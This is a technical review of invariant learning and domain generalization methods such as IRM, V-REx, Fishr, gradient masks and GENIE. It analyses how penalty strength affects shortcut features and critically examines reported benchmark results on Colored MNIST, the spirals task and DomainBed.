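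They also checked the substitute in a network trained with ERM. The cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the Hessian's diagonal was above 0.996 in both environments, which is strong evidence that the two have the same pattern across weights near an ordinary minimum. But cosine similarity ignores overall scale, and a penalty that compares environments depends on scale. The result also provides no evidence about points like u, where the curvature in one environment is negative.

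Fishr adds little computation because its penalty applies only to the final layer. On the image dataset with 14,343 final-layer weights, it added 2.7% to training time. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* predicts that as the penalty grows, IGA can eliminate a shortcut at a finite penalty weight, while Fishr only shrinks it.

### Gradient alignment in reasoning distillation

Cheng and colleagues apply the idea of agreeing gradients to language models. Their method, Invariant Gradient Alignment, is also abbreviated IGA, but it is the exponential mask described earlier, not a penalty. A larger model, GPT-4.5, rewrote the problems, and the student was LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The dataset had 39,000 sets left after a check that the four versions of each problem, one per subject area, shared the same logic.

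Their ablations suggest that the mask accounts for less than a third of the 14.3-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One subject area only | 65.8% |
| Four subject areas, unrelated problems grouped together, with mask | 73.6% |
| Four subject areas, plain averaging | 75.1% |
| Four subject areas, binary AND-mask | 77.3% |
| Four subject areas, exponential mask | 79.4% |

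Plain averaging over matched problems reaches 75.1%, and the exponential mask adds 4.3 points. Masking with unrelated problems in a group does worse than plain averaging over matched ones, presumably because the gradients then differ for reasons unrelated to subject area. The ordinary fine-tuning baseline scores 10 points below plain averaging, which is hard to explain because the paper describes the baseline as using the same rewritten problems without the grouping. Until that gap is explained, the mask's 4.3-point gain over plain averaging is a better estimate of its effect than its 14.3-point gain over the baseline.

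Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the student's internal representations varied between versions of the same problem. The variance was 0.142 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.072 with plain averaging and 0.031 with the mask. It was not normalized for scale, so smaller representations would also lower it.

They claim to prove that every sufficiently small masked step lowers the pooled loss plus τ/2 times the total gradient variance, which would make the mask act much like a penalty. This sum is the plain form of Koyama and Yamaguchi's objective with λ = τ/2. The two-bump landscape is a counterexample. At a distance of 1 from u on the side away from s, with their setting of τ = 0.5, the masked gradient moves the model towards u, as the pooled gradient does. The sum rises by about 1.9 per unit of distance as the model moves towards u, because the gradients disagree more closer to u. A penalty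 with the same weight would push the model away from u, but the mask only slows its approach.

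## How penalty strength changes what is learned

A penalty's strength can matter as much as the choice of penalty. In the earlier examples, a weak penalty often left the unshared minimum in place, while a strong one sometimes created new minima or removed the shared one. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui) derives some of these effects by calculating how much weight a simple model puts on a shortcut at each penalty strength. In that model, some penalties remove the shortcut at a finite strength, and others only reduce its weight.

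### A weight with two factors

In their model, a feature X has weight β = wθ in the prediction. The parameter w controls how strongly the first layer passes the feature on, and θ is the weight that the second layer gives it. For one feature, up to a constant, the objective is

F(w, θ) = −a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)(wθ)² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)w² + ½μθ².

- a is the signal, the mean of X times the label over the pooled data.
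- m is the mean of X², which sets the curvature of the loss in β.
- μ is the weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameters.
- γ is the environmental sensitivity, which measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments.
- λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of a quadratic penalty on w and a quartic penalty on the product wθ. (The second is quadratic in β but of fourth degree in the parameters.)

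At the minimum, β has the same sign as a, and its size is

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

The two penalties differ in how they grow with β. Many pairs of w and θ have the same product β, and for the first penalty, the smallest value among these pairs is √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))·|β|. Its slope is constant down to zero, so a large enough λ₂ outweighs the signal and β becomes exactly zero. The quartic penalty is proportional to β², so its slope is zero at β = 0 and it can't eliminate a feature that the model would otherwise learn.

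Wang, He and Cui take their method from the physicist Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a particular temperature. If θ takes its best value for each w, the objective near w = 0 is a constant plus ½rw² + ¼uw⁴, where u is positive and

r = μ + λ₂γ − a²/μ.

The feature grows when r is negative, because w = 0 is then a local maximum, and disappears when r is positive, because w = 0 is then a minimum. Raising λ₂ changes r from negative to positive, as heating does for the magnet, while λ₄ affects only u.

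### A shortcut with opposite signals

Suppose the shortcut and the label are each +1 or −1. They agree on 95% of examples in environment A and 35% in environment B, so the signals are 0.9 and −0.3. Then m = 1, and we can set μ = 0.1 and γ = 1.

| Training | Signal | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B alone | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Pooled (ERM) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pooled, λ₂ = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
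| Pooled, λ₄ = 9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Pooled, λ₄ = 99 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

The pooled minimum is a compromise that minimizes neither environment's loss. At a weight of 0.2, B's loss is 0.58, compared with 0.50 if the model ignored the shortcut.

The quadratic penalty removes the shortcut only when combined with weight decay. When weight decay is reduced to μ = 0.01, the λ₂ needed to remove the shortcut rises from 0.8 to about 9. Without weight decay, no finite λ₂ is enough, because shrinking w reduces the penalty and enlarging θ compensates for the smaller w.

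### The range that keeps the stable feature

A penalty that removes the shortcut may also remove a feature we want. Setting r to zero gives the strength at which a feature disappears:

λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ.

If this threshold is lower for the shortcut than for the stable feature, any strength between the two thresholds removes the shortcut and keeps some of the stable feature. Suppose the stable feature has a signal of 0.5 in both environments and a sensitivity of 0.1. It disappears at λ₂ = 24, so the useful range is 0.8 to 24. Over most of this range, however, the stable feature loses much of its weight, which falls from 0.40 without a penalty to 0.37 at λ₂ = 0.8 and 0.17 at λ₂ = 10. If its sensitivity were 3 or more, no strength would remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature.

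The amount of data affects this range because a stable feature's average can differ between samples by chance. Wang, He and Cui tested this on a synthetic task with four environments, using a penalty on differences between the environments' feature means. The stable feature's measured sensitivity was 0.0286 with 256 samples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192. Given its signal of 0.6 and their weight decay of 0.2, the formula predicts that it disappears at a penalty strength of about 56 with the smaller samples and about 3,000 with the larger ones. The shortcut's threshold is below 1 in both cases. In their runs, the stable feature was indeed damaged earlier with the smaller samples.

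### Classifying the objectives

The same expansion near zero weights shows which existing objectives contain a quadratic term. The table shows each one applied to the pooled example, where ERM's shortcut weight is 0.2. The penalty strengths are on different scales, so a smaller value does not mean a better method.

| Objective | Lowest-order effect | Shortcut weight in the example |
|---|---|---|
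| IGA | Quadratic | 0 from λ = 0.28 |
| Fish | Quadratic, of either sign | 0 from λ = 0.37 |
| V-REx | Quartic if losses at zero weights are equal | 0.02 at λ = 12.5 |
| IRMv1 | Quartic | 0.02 at λ = 10 |
| Fishr | Quartic | 0.02 at λ = 185 |
| GroupDRO | Changes the pooled signal | 0 |

IGA penalises both w and θ in proportion to the variance of the signal between environments. It therefore removes the shortcut even without weight decay, and it does not penalise a feature whose signal and scale are the same in every environment.

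Fish's quadratic term depends on the product of the environments' signals. In the example this product is negative, and Fish suppresses the shortcut. For a feature with a signal of 0.5 in both environments, the product is positive and the term favors the feature instead. Along θ = 0, the objective is (0.05 − 0.25λ)w², which falls without limit as |w| grows if λ exceeds 0.2. Wang, He and Cui prove that Fish loses local stability at a finite strength whenever its quadratic term has negative curvature in some direction, and they had to cut off their Fish curves where training became unstable.

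V-REx fits the quartic description only when the environments' losses are equal at zero weights. If A's labels are noisier, so that its loss is 0.5 higher at every weight, a strong V-REx penalty raises the shortcut weight from 0.2 towards 0.42, where the two losses are equal. This is the sensitivity to unequal label noise described earlier.

The leading term of the IRMv1 penalty depends on the mean squared signal, not its variance, so it penalises even a perfectly stable feature while that feature's weight is small. IRMv1's higher-order terms can make the shortcut weight change unevenly as the penalty strength λ grows. Fishr's leading term is quartic in w, so it never changes the sign of r.

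GroupDRO succeeds in the example because the signals have opposite signs, so any shortcut weight that lowers the loss in one environment raises it in the other. If B's signal were +0.3, GroupDRO would only lower the shortcut weight from ERM's 0.5 to 0.2. In Wang, He and Cui's synthetic task, the shortcut had a positive signal in all four training environments, and GroupDRO's shortcut weight levelled off above zero.

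### From two parameters to networks

For the two-parameter model, the theory's predictions of the signal strengths at which a feature starts to grow were within 0.000005 of the measured values. The penalty strength that removes a shortcut was also estimated, using only the final weights of trained models. Of 52 settings, 24 were excluded because too few runs had a clearly nonzero shortcut weight for a reliable fit. The other 28 passed the quality checks.

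Near the threshold, training with a quadratic penalty slows down because the curvature that pulls w back to zero disappears there. If training stops too early, the model may therefore still use a shortcut that further training would remove.

The same broad patterns also appeared in ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers trained on the synthetic task. Quadratic objectives suppressed the shortcut at finite penalty strengths, while quartic ones shrank it gradually. But the strengths at which this happened depended on the network, as did the behaviour under strong penalties.

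The MNIST experiment used the bright corner marker as the shortcut. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would have an AUC of 0.75 on the test labels. In one version, the environments contained the same digit images and differed only in their markers. In the other, each environment had its own images, matched by digit and rough appearance. The marker response below is relative to ERM's, and the digit AUC measures performance on the correct labels.

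| Images | Objective | Marker response | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | Matching feature means | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, λ = 10⁶ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
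| Different | Fishr, λ = 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment had the same images, V-REx and Fishr, which are quartic, did as well as matching the means, which is quadratic. IGA is also quadratic according to the theory, but it damaged digit recognition early. A small leftover shortcut can evidently be harmless, so the classification doesn't predict which objective will work best.

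When the environments had different images, the penalty strengths that removed the marker overlapped with those that lost the digits. Each environment also had only a quarter as many training images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from that of real differences between the images. The results in the table come from scans over many strengths, with test performance visible for each. The scans show that useful strengths exist, but a user would still have to find them without test data.

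### Unknown sensitivities

The formula is exact only for the two-parameter model with squared error and the two explicit penalties. For other smooth objectives, it describes features whose weights are near zero. It describes where training can settle but not how a network finds its features.

A more basic problem is that γ is an input to the theory. Wang, He and Cui state that the true environmental sensitivities can't be identified from associations in finitely many training environments without further assumptions about structure or causes. For example, a shortcut with the same signal in A and B would look stable, so neither IGA nor V-REx would penalise it.

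Sensitivity can also depend on how features are combined. In one experiment, two features contain the same background disturbance with opposite signs, so their sum is stable although each one varies. Penalizing each feature separately destroyed this useful sum. Penalizing the pair together preserved it and suppressed a separate shortcut, but that penalty was given the true sensitivities. Methods that had to work from data did not consistently preserve the sum and suppress the shortcut.

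### Why the penalty starts late

These experiments kept each penalty's strength fixed from the first step. However, users of IRM and V-REx usually start with little or no penalty and raise it later, which is called penalty annealing. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* follows the original IRM experiments in waiting 190 steps before imposing a large penalty, with a weight between 10,000 and 100,000.

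The two-factor model shows why delaying the penalty can help. When the stable feature has a signal of 0.5 in both environments and IRMv1 uses λ = 100, a run that starts with a weight near zero gets stuck at about 0.008. IRMv1 adds this minimum near zero, in this example once λ exceeds about 12. If ERM first brings the weight to 0.4, minimizing the same IRMv1 objective then raises it to about 0.498.

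Krueger and colleagues observed a similar effect for both IRM and V-REx on Colored MNIST. They got their best results by raising the penalty after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). Raising it before the network had learned useful features pushed the network towards a constant prediction. If they raised it after the network had begun to memorise the training set, both penalties were already too small to guide training much.

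One paper suggests raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen, which requires only data from the training environments. The paper calls its evidence observational, since the rule came from looking at runs on the same task.

Other researchers also found the penalty schedule important. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) reports that increasing the IRM penalty linearly from zero was crucial for convergence. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) compares nine penalised methods, each with five penalty weights, and all failed when trained from a random initialization. Training with ERM first helped, but too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20%. Those comparisons used test performance to choose the penalty weight and stopping time, so a user who can't tune on test data would probably get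 worse results.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains on Colored MNIST with ERM for 400 steps, then switches to IRM or V-REx. It suggests that this simple switch can probably replace more delicate schedules, and that lowering the learning rate after the switch makes training more stable. It did not test either suggestion separately.

The first phase also limits what the second can achieve. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses a two-layer network trained with ERM and IRMv1. It concludes that a network can hardly learn a useful feature under the penalty if ERM has learned it poorly. It proposes training in rounds that add new features while retaining the old ones, before applying any penalty.

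### Pareto IRM

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the fixed penalty weight with weights that change during training. They treat the average loss and the penalties as separate goals. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

Minimizing loss + λ × penalty with a fixed λ can't reach every Pareto-optimal model. Suppose three models have an average loss and penalty of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None beats another on both measures, so all three are Pareto-optimal. The middle model has a lower total than the first only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than the third only if λ is below 0.67. No λ meets both conditions, so the middle model is never selected, even if it is the one we want.

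Reweighting the objectives doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. In Kamath and colleagues' two-input problem, the solution that uses colour scores better than the digit-only solution under any weighting of average loss and IRMv1 penalty. Of the two, only the digit-only solution has the same loss in every environment. Chen and colleagues therefore add V-REx's penalty, the variance of the losses across environments, as a third objective. They prove that the combination recovers the solutions of the original IRM in two-input problems of this type.

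The first phase of training uses ERM alone. In the second, an algorithm recalculates the weights on the three losses at every step to bring the losses towards a chosen ratio. The usual preferences are 1 for the average loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance, so the target variance is a trillionth of the average loss. The user still has to choose these numbers, but Chen and colleagues report that results depend little on the exact choice.

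| Method | Colored MNIST | Version where the digit is the stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 + V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |

Pareto IRM clearly improves on IRMv1 in the second task, but V-REx alone achieves most of that gain. The remaining differences of 0.6 and 0.8 points are about the size of the variation between runs. On six datasets with more realistic shifts, Pareto IRM had an average rank of 2.17 among nine methods, compared with 4.00 for the fixed-weight combination and 4.50 for ERM. In an independent test on Colored MNIST, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that Pareto IRM's confidence matched its accuracy about as consistently across environments as three other IRM methods' did.

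Adding V-REx also brings back the problem of unequal label noise. In the two-environment regression, no weights make both penalties zero. The variance penalty favours the shortcut, and the usual preferences put a hundred times more emphasis on it than on the other penalty.

Chen and colleagues also use the three losses to choose among trained models, instead of relying on validation accuracy alone. For IRMv1 on a version of Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy in the worst environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below the 50% that guessing would give. A low penalty on the training environments is weak evidence that a model will do well on a new one. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), methods that reduced the IRMv1 penalty to similar levels in training performed noticeably differently on the test environment.

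## Results from trained networks

Networks trained on pooled environments often learn shortcuts, but experiments rarely show that an unshared minimum is the cause. The clearest evidence comes from a synthetic task in which the researchers know which inputs are shortcuts. On photographs, gradient masks and risk penalties have mostly failed to beat ERM, and one of the larger reported gains comes from an optimiser that doesn't use environment labels.

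### The spirals task

In the spirals task, two inputs give each point's position on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determines the point's class. The other 32 inputs contain a shortcut that is easier to learn but specific to each environment. Parascandolo and colleagues trained networks on 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. Each test example had its own random shortcut, so a network that relied on shortcuts would score about 50%.

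A version with only two shortcut inputs illustrates the effect of pooling. In environment A, a vertical line through the shortcut inputs separates the classes, and in environment B a horizontal line does. A diagonal line separates them in both. Training on A or B alone would not find the diagonal, but it is the natural choice for the pooled data. The diagonal fits both environments perfectly, so it lies where two valleys cross, like the patchwork solution to the chess books.

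With 32 shortcut inputs and tens of environments, the pooled boundary is still linear. It leaves a wide margin between the classes, needs only small weights, is quick to learn and works on fresh examples from the training environments. Standard regularisation favours such solutions, so it does little to steer a network towards the spirals. Parascandolo and colleagues tried dropout, batch normalisation and penalties on large weights, and none of these networks did significantly better than chance. Domain-adversarial networks (DANN) didn't either. They learn features that do not reveal which environment an example came from, but a network can meet that requirement using shortcuts alone.

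Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Its best configuration had a threshold of 1, which requires unanimous agreement. IRM did not match it, but the search covered penalty weights only up to 1,000, while other experiments with IRM have used 10,000 or more.

To save computation, Parascandolo and colleagues stopped any run with training accuracy above 97% and test accuracy below 60%, so they would have missed a network that learned the shortcuts first and the spirals much later. ERM does not always fail on this task, since it learned the spirals when trained on 1,024 environments.

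### The spirals task with 16 environments

Shahtalebi and colleagues repeated the task with 16 environments, holding out each in turn as the test environment. For each test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of training settings and trained three networks with each combination. They chose the settings in two ways, using held-out data from either the training environments or the test environment.

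| Method | Tuned on training environments | Tuned on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.25% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

The scores for individual environments make it doubtful that ERM's 94.2% shows pooled training can find the spirals with only 15 training environments, given the right settings.

If a held-out environment has a single shortcut, a linear rule based on other environments' shortcuts gets either every example right or every example wrong. This is because the new shortcut changes sign with the class, and its direction happens to either agree with the rule or oppose it. Many of the scores fit this pattern. With environment 1 held out, the SAND-mask scored 1.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With environment 8 held out, ERM scored 33.3% with a margin of 27.2, which is what runs of 0%, 0%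 and 100% would produce if the margin is a standard error.

Tuning on the test environment would then favor settings that scored well by luck. Suppose each run independently has an even chance of scoring 0% or 100%. There is a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 settings scores 100% on all three runs, even if no network has learned anything about the spirals.

The results were different when environment 0 was held out. ERM scored 51.4% and 49.3% under the two kinds of tuning, with little variation between runs. This would make sense if the examples in environment 0 had independent random shortcuts, as in Parascandolo and colleagues' test set, because no shortcut rule could then score well by luck. No method scored above 63.5% on this environment. The 94.2% is therefore weak evidence that ERM found the shared pattern, and the success with 1,024 environments is much stronger evidence that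 it can.

The AND-mask's results are harder to attribute to luck. Tuned on the training environments, it scored at least 97.8% in 11 of the 15 cases where environment 0 was part of the training data, but only 52.6% when environment 0 was held out. If that environment has random shortcuts, including it in training would help any method, because only the spirals predict its labels. The search may also have put the mask at a disadvantage. It drew the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, and with 15 training environments only thresholds above 0.867 require unanimity, so about 13% of the draws tested unanimity, the rule that had worked best in 2020.

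Shahtalebi and colleagues also looked for signs of dead zones. They trained the AND-mask from 20 random starts, using the best settings known for it. It failed to solve the task without momentum, and its accuracy fell when they added noise to the spiral inputs. Results also depended heavily on the initial weights. Dead zones would cause all of this, but momentum also smooths out noisy gradients, so the experiment does not prove that the networks were stuck in a dead zone.

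### Random labels and wrong labels

If a dataset's labels are random, there is no shared pattern to learn, and a network can fit the training set only by memorising it. Parascandolo and colleagues used random labels to test the AND-mask on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They treated every image as its own environment and compared gradient signs across batches of 80. Networks memorised the random labels under ordinary training, but even a small increase in the threshold for sign agreement prevented this. With the correct labels, networks still learned and generalised under the mask, although accuracy fell at high thresholds.

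They then randomised only 25% of the labels. With ordinary training, the network eventually memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the AND-mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled training images, the masked network's accuracy was well below chance because it predicted the correct labels, which counted as errors.

The best threshold was 0.2, which requires gradients from at least 48 of the 80 images to have the same sign. Random signs would meet this requirement about 9% of the time. A stricter threshold could also block the correct pattern, since the gradient from a mislabelled cow image opposes the features that identify cows. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the thought experiment with cows on grass, they argue that one dataset is enough to reject grass, because it appears in only 80% of the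 cow pictures. But if some images labelled "cow" contained no cow, the same reasoning would start to count against the cow too.

These results show that disagreement between gradients can separate memorisation from learning, but not how the method would handle a shortcut that most images share. For example, grass that appears behind 80% of cows would easily pass a threshold of 0.2.

### Copying a player in CoinRun

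CoinRun is a game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to collect coins. The look and layout vary between levels, but the physics and goals stay the same. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong agent on the full range of levels. They trained a second network to copy that agent's action probabilities, using 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels. The test set had 2,000 states, each from a different new level.

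"Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary" also tested the AND-mask on networks trained to copy an agent that plays CoinRun, with 1,024 trials using the mask and 1,024 without it. The ten best masked runs copied the agent more accurately on new levels than the ten best ordinary runs did. These data are more complicated than the spirals, but the evidence for an effect of shared gradients is weaker, because the best runs were chosen by test loss and the masked version had two extra settings to tune. The experiment also measured only how closely the networks copied the agent, not how many coins they would have collected.

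### DomainBed

Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from tuning. DomainBed, the code library by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, gives every method the same datasets, networks and search for training settings. It offers three ways to choose among the resulting models:

- Set aside 20% of the data from each training domain and choose the model that does best on it.
- Hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains.
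- Choose the model that does best on data from the test domain, without stopping training early.

The third can show what a method could achieve, but it relies on test-domain data, which a real user would not have. According to Shahtalebi and colleagues, DomainBed's main finding was that no existing method significantly outperformed ERM when researchers could not tune on the test domain.

Their own tables, from 2021, compare 16 methods on seven datasets. Two of these are versions of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits, and the rest contain images of objects, scenes or animals. In PACS and DomainNet, the domains are styles such as photographs and sketches, while in TerraIncognita they are the locations of wildlife cameras. The figures below are percentages, for models tuned on the training domains. CORAL, which matches the covariances of a network's features across domains, had the highest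 average.

| Method | Average, all seven datasets | Average without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| ERM | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| AND-mask | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| SAND-mask | 64.6 | 70.0 |

Most of ERM's lead over the masks and penalties comes from DomainNet, a difficult dataset on which ERM scored 40.9%, the AND-mask 37.2% and the other four methods between 32.1% and 33.9%. On the remaining six datasets, ERM and these five methods scored within about a point of one another.

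Tuning on the test domain did not reverse the result. ERM's average rose to 68.7%, while V-REx averaged 68.2%, the AND-mask 67.5% and the SAND-mask 67.2%. If unshared minima were a major cause of ERM's errors on these datasets, and the masks avoided those minima, the masks should have outperformed ERM here.

### Colored MNIST

The exception is Colored MNIST, where IRM and V-REx clearly beat ERM when researchers tune on the test domain. In DomainBed's version, the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

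The table lists the accuracy Shahtalebi and colleagues report for the domain where colour matches only 10% of the time, and the average over all three domains.

| Method | 10% domain, tuned on training domains | 10% domain, tuned on the test domain | Average, tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| AND-mask | 10.0 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| SAND-mask | 10.3 | 31.6 | 62.3 |
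| V-REx | 10.2 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

When tuned on the training domains, every method scored about 10% in the reversed domain, the accuracy expected of a network that follows colour alone. In the other two domains, following colour gives an average accuracy of 85%, while reading the digits perfectly gives only 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Tuning on those domains will therefore select a network that uses colour, even if the search has also produced a better one. Changing the validation data raised IRM's accuracy in the reversed domain from 10.2% to 58.5%.

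The abstract of the SAND-mask paper claims a significant improvement on the best previous accuracy for Colored MNIST, but the paper's tables do not support this. With test-domain tuning, the SAND-mask reaches 62.3%, which is lower than IRM, V-REx and two other methods. The paper also mentions a 15% gap over the AND-mask, but the averages in the table differ by only 3.7 points.

Most of the SAND-mask's improvement over ERM does not come from ignoring colour. Its largest gain was in the domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time, where it scored 79.9% compared with ERM's 71.8%. A network that read digits perfectly but ignored colour would score about 75% there, so the SAND-mask network must have used colour to do better. In the reversed domain, the SAND-mask gained only 2.9 points.

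Colored MNIST is also a poor example of a minimum that appears only when environments are pooled. When the reversed domain is held out, colour predicts the label in both training domains, so a network trained on either one would learn to use it. As in the two-environment regression, averaging only determines how much weight the network gives colour.

### GENIE

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, report larger gains from GENIE, an optimiser that trains on the ordinary pooled loss and needs no environment labels. The one-step generalization ratio is the reduction in test loss from one training step divided by the reduction in training loss. A ratio near 1 means the step reduced the loss almost as much on fresh data as on the training data.

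Cho and colleagues conjecture that models generalise better when all parameters contribute evenly to this ratio. GENIE therefore gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients are consistent from batch to batch, and smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are large or noisy. It also adds noise to the updates and randomly skips some of them.

In the published algorithm, the step for each parameter is proportional to

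m × (m²/v) × tanh(1/σ²),

where m is the running mean of the gradient, v is the running mean of its square, and σ² = v − m² is its variance. When gradients are small, the last factor is almost exactly 1, and the step is the mean gradient times m²/(m² + σ²). GENIE then works like a smooth gradient mask, except that it compares batches over time instead of environments. For gradients of 0.9 and 1.1, with equal weight on each, the multiplier is 0.99. For 0.22 and −0.15 it is 0.03. Like the exponential mask, GENIE without its random components can therefore stop at the same points as ordinary descent, including unshared minima.

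The main results are for a ResNet-50, an image network that had already learned from the large ImageNet dataset.

| Dataset | Adam | SAM | FAD | GENIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.4 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 52.0 |
| DomainNet | 43.0 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

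GENIE's reported 5.69% improvement over Adam is relative. The absolute difference is 3.6 percentage points, and more than two fifths of it comes from TerraIncognita. In a separate table covering the four datasets other than DomainNet, GENIE averaged 72.6%, compared with 69.0% for V-REx, 68.9% for ERM and 68.5% for IRM. Changing the optimiser therefore helped more than adding the V-REx or IRM penalty.

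The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores for the other optimisers in the table above come from an earlier paper. When Cho and colleagues ran some of these optimisers themselves, the results were often quite different. SGD scored 69.8% on PACS after 5,000 steps, compared with 79.9% in the earlier paper. SAM scored 69.4% on OfficeHome, compared with 68.0% in the earlier paper and 70% for GENIE.

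An ablation on PACS supports GENIE's main idea. Adjusting the step sizes, without the added noise or skipped updates, raised accuracy from 84.2% to 87.4%. Adding only the noise or only the skipped updates lowered it to about 85%, while adding both raised it to 88.4%. This pattern is odd, and the published formula would make the noise almost zero when gradients are small. The code may scale the noise differently.

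Cho and colleagues explain the improvement with a picture of a simulated loss landscape based on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Each corner is a local minimum of one source domain. From the same starting point, SGD and Adam quickly follow the steep slopes, while GENIE moves towards a flatter region over the 30 steps shown. Cho and colleagues take fast convergence as a sign of overfitting to particular domains. The picture illustrates this hypothesis but does not show where a ResNet-50 trained on photographs ends up.

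A different experiment in the same paper counts against this explanation. When Cho and colleagues trained on one domain and tested on the others, GENIE averaged 58.5% on four datasets and Adam 51.2%. This 7.3-point lead is larger than GENIE's 4.2-point lead on the same datasets after training on several domains. With a single training domain, no other domain's loss enters the average, so pooling can't have created the minimum that GENIE avoided, and something else must account for at least part of its advantage.

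These single-domain results also give a rough idea of the noise. CORAL has nothing to match when there is only one domain, and adding it to Adam left every score unchanged. Adding it to GENIE still changed the scores by 0.7 to 2.2 points, so differences of a point or two between methods in these tables may mean little.

### A comparison from 2026

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compare ERM with several invariant methods and propose one of their own. Their method trains one network to identify the object and another to identify the shortcut, such as the background. It then penalises the first network for relying on the same parts of the image as the second. Someone must label the shortcut in advance.

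The experiments used Colored MNIST, the waterbird images, and Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dogs in which breeds and backgrounds appear in new combinations at test time. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut. The last row shows the version of eX2L that did best on the hard Spawrious task.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
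|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| IRM | 64.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 35.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| GroupDRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 54.4 |
| eX2L | 67.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 66.3 |

ERM looks far worse than the other methods on the first two datasets, but it was also the only one that drew its training examples at random. The others drew equally from each environment or group, so they saw the rare combinations more often.

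Medina and colleagues tested how sampling affects eX2L. For the version in the table, balanced sampling raised worst-group validation accuracy from 53.4% to 85.7% on the waterbirds and from 5.4% to 66.4% on Colored MNIST. The gain on Colored MNIST is larger than any gap between ERM and the other methods in the table, while the gain on the waterbirds is about half the size of those gaps. Balanced sampling still minimises an average, but it changes each group's weight in that average. ERM with balanced sampling would have been a fairer baseline and might have closed much of the gap with the other methods.

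On the hard Spawrious task, ERM did about as well as DANN and GroupDRO even with random sampling, and IRM was almost 20 points worse. The best version of eX2L beat ERM by 11 points, but its result varied by 8.7 points across three runs. Three of the five versions did worse than ERM, so the gain depends on choosing the right measure of overlap.

This comparison and the one for GENIE both use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and neither tests today's much larger pretrained models. Parascandolo and colleagues suggested in 2020 that pretraining could help ordinary training, because a network could select useful features it already had, which it would otherwise learn more slowly than the shortcuts. This may be one reason ERM is hard to beat on photographs. If so, the spirals task, where networks start from random weights, would exaggerate the problem for pretrained models. Testing this would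 require comparing ERM and the invariant methods with and without pretraining.

### Evidence about the cause

Higher accuracy on new domains does not show that a method escaped an unshared minimum, because masks and penalties also change the speed of training and how closely a network fits its data, and either can affect accuracy. To identify the cause, researchers would need to examine each environment's loss at the point where ordinary training stopped, then show that the mask or penalty led to a different kind of point and that this accounted for the higher accuracy.

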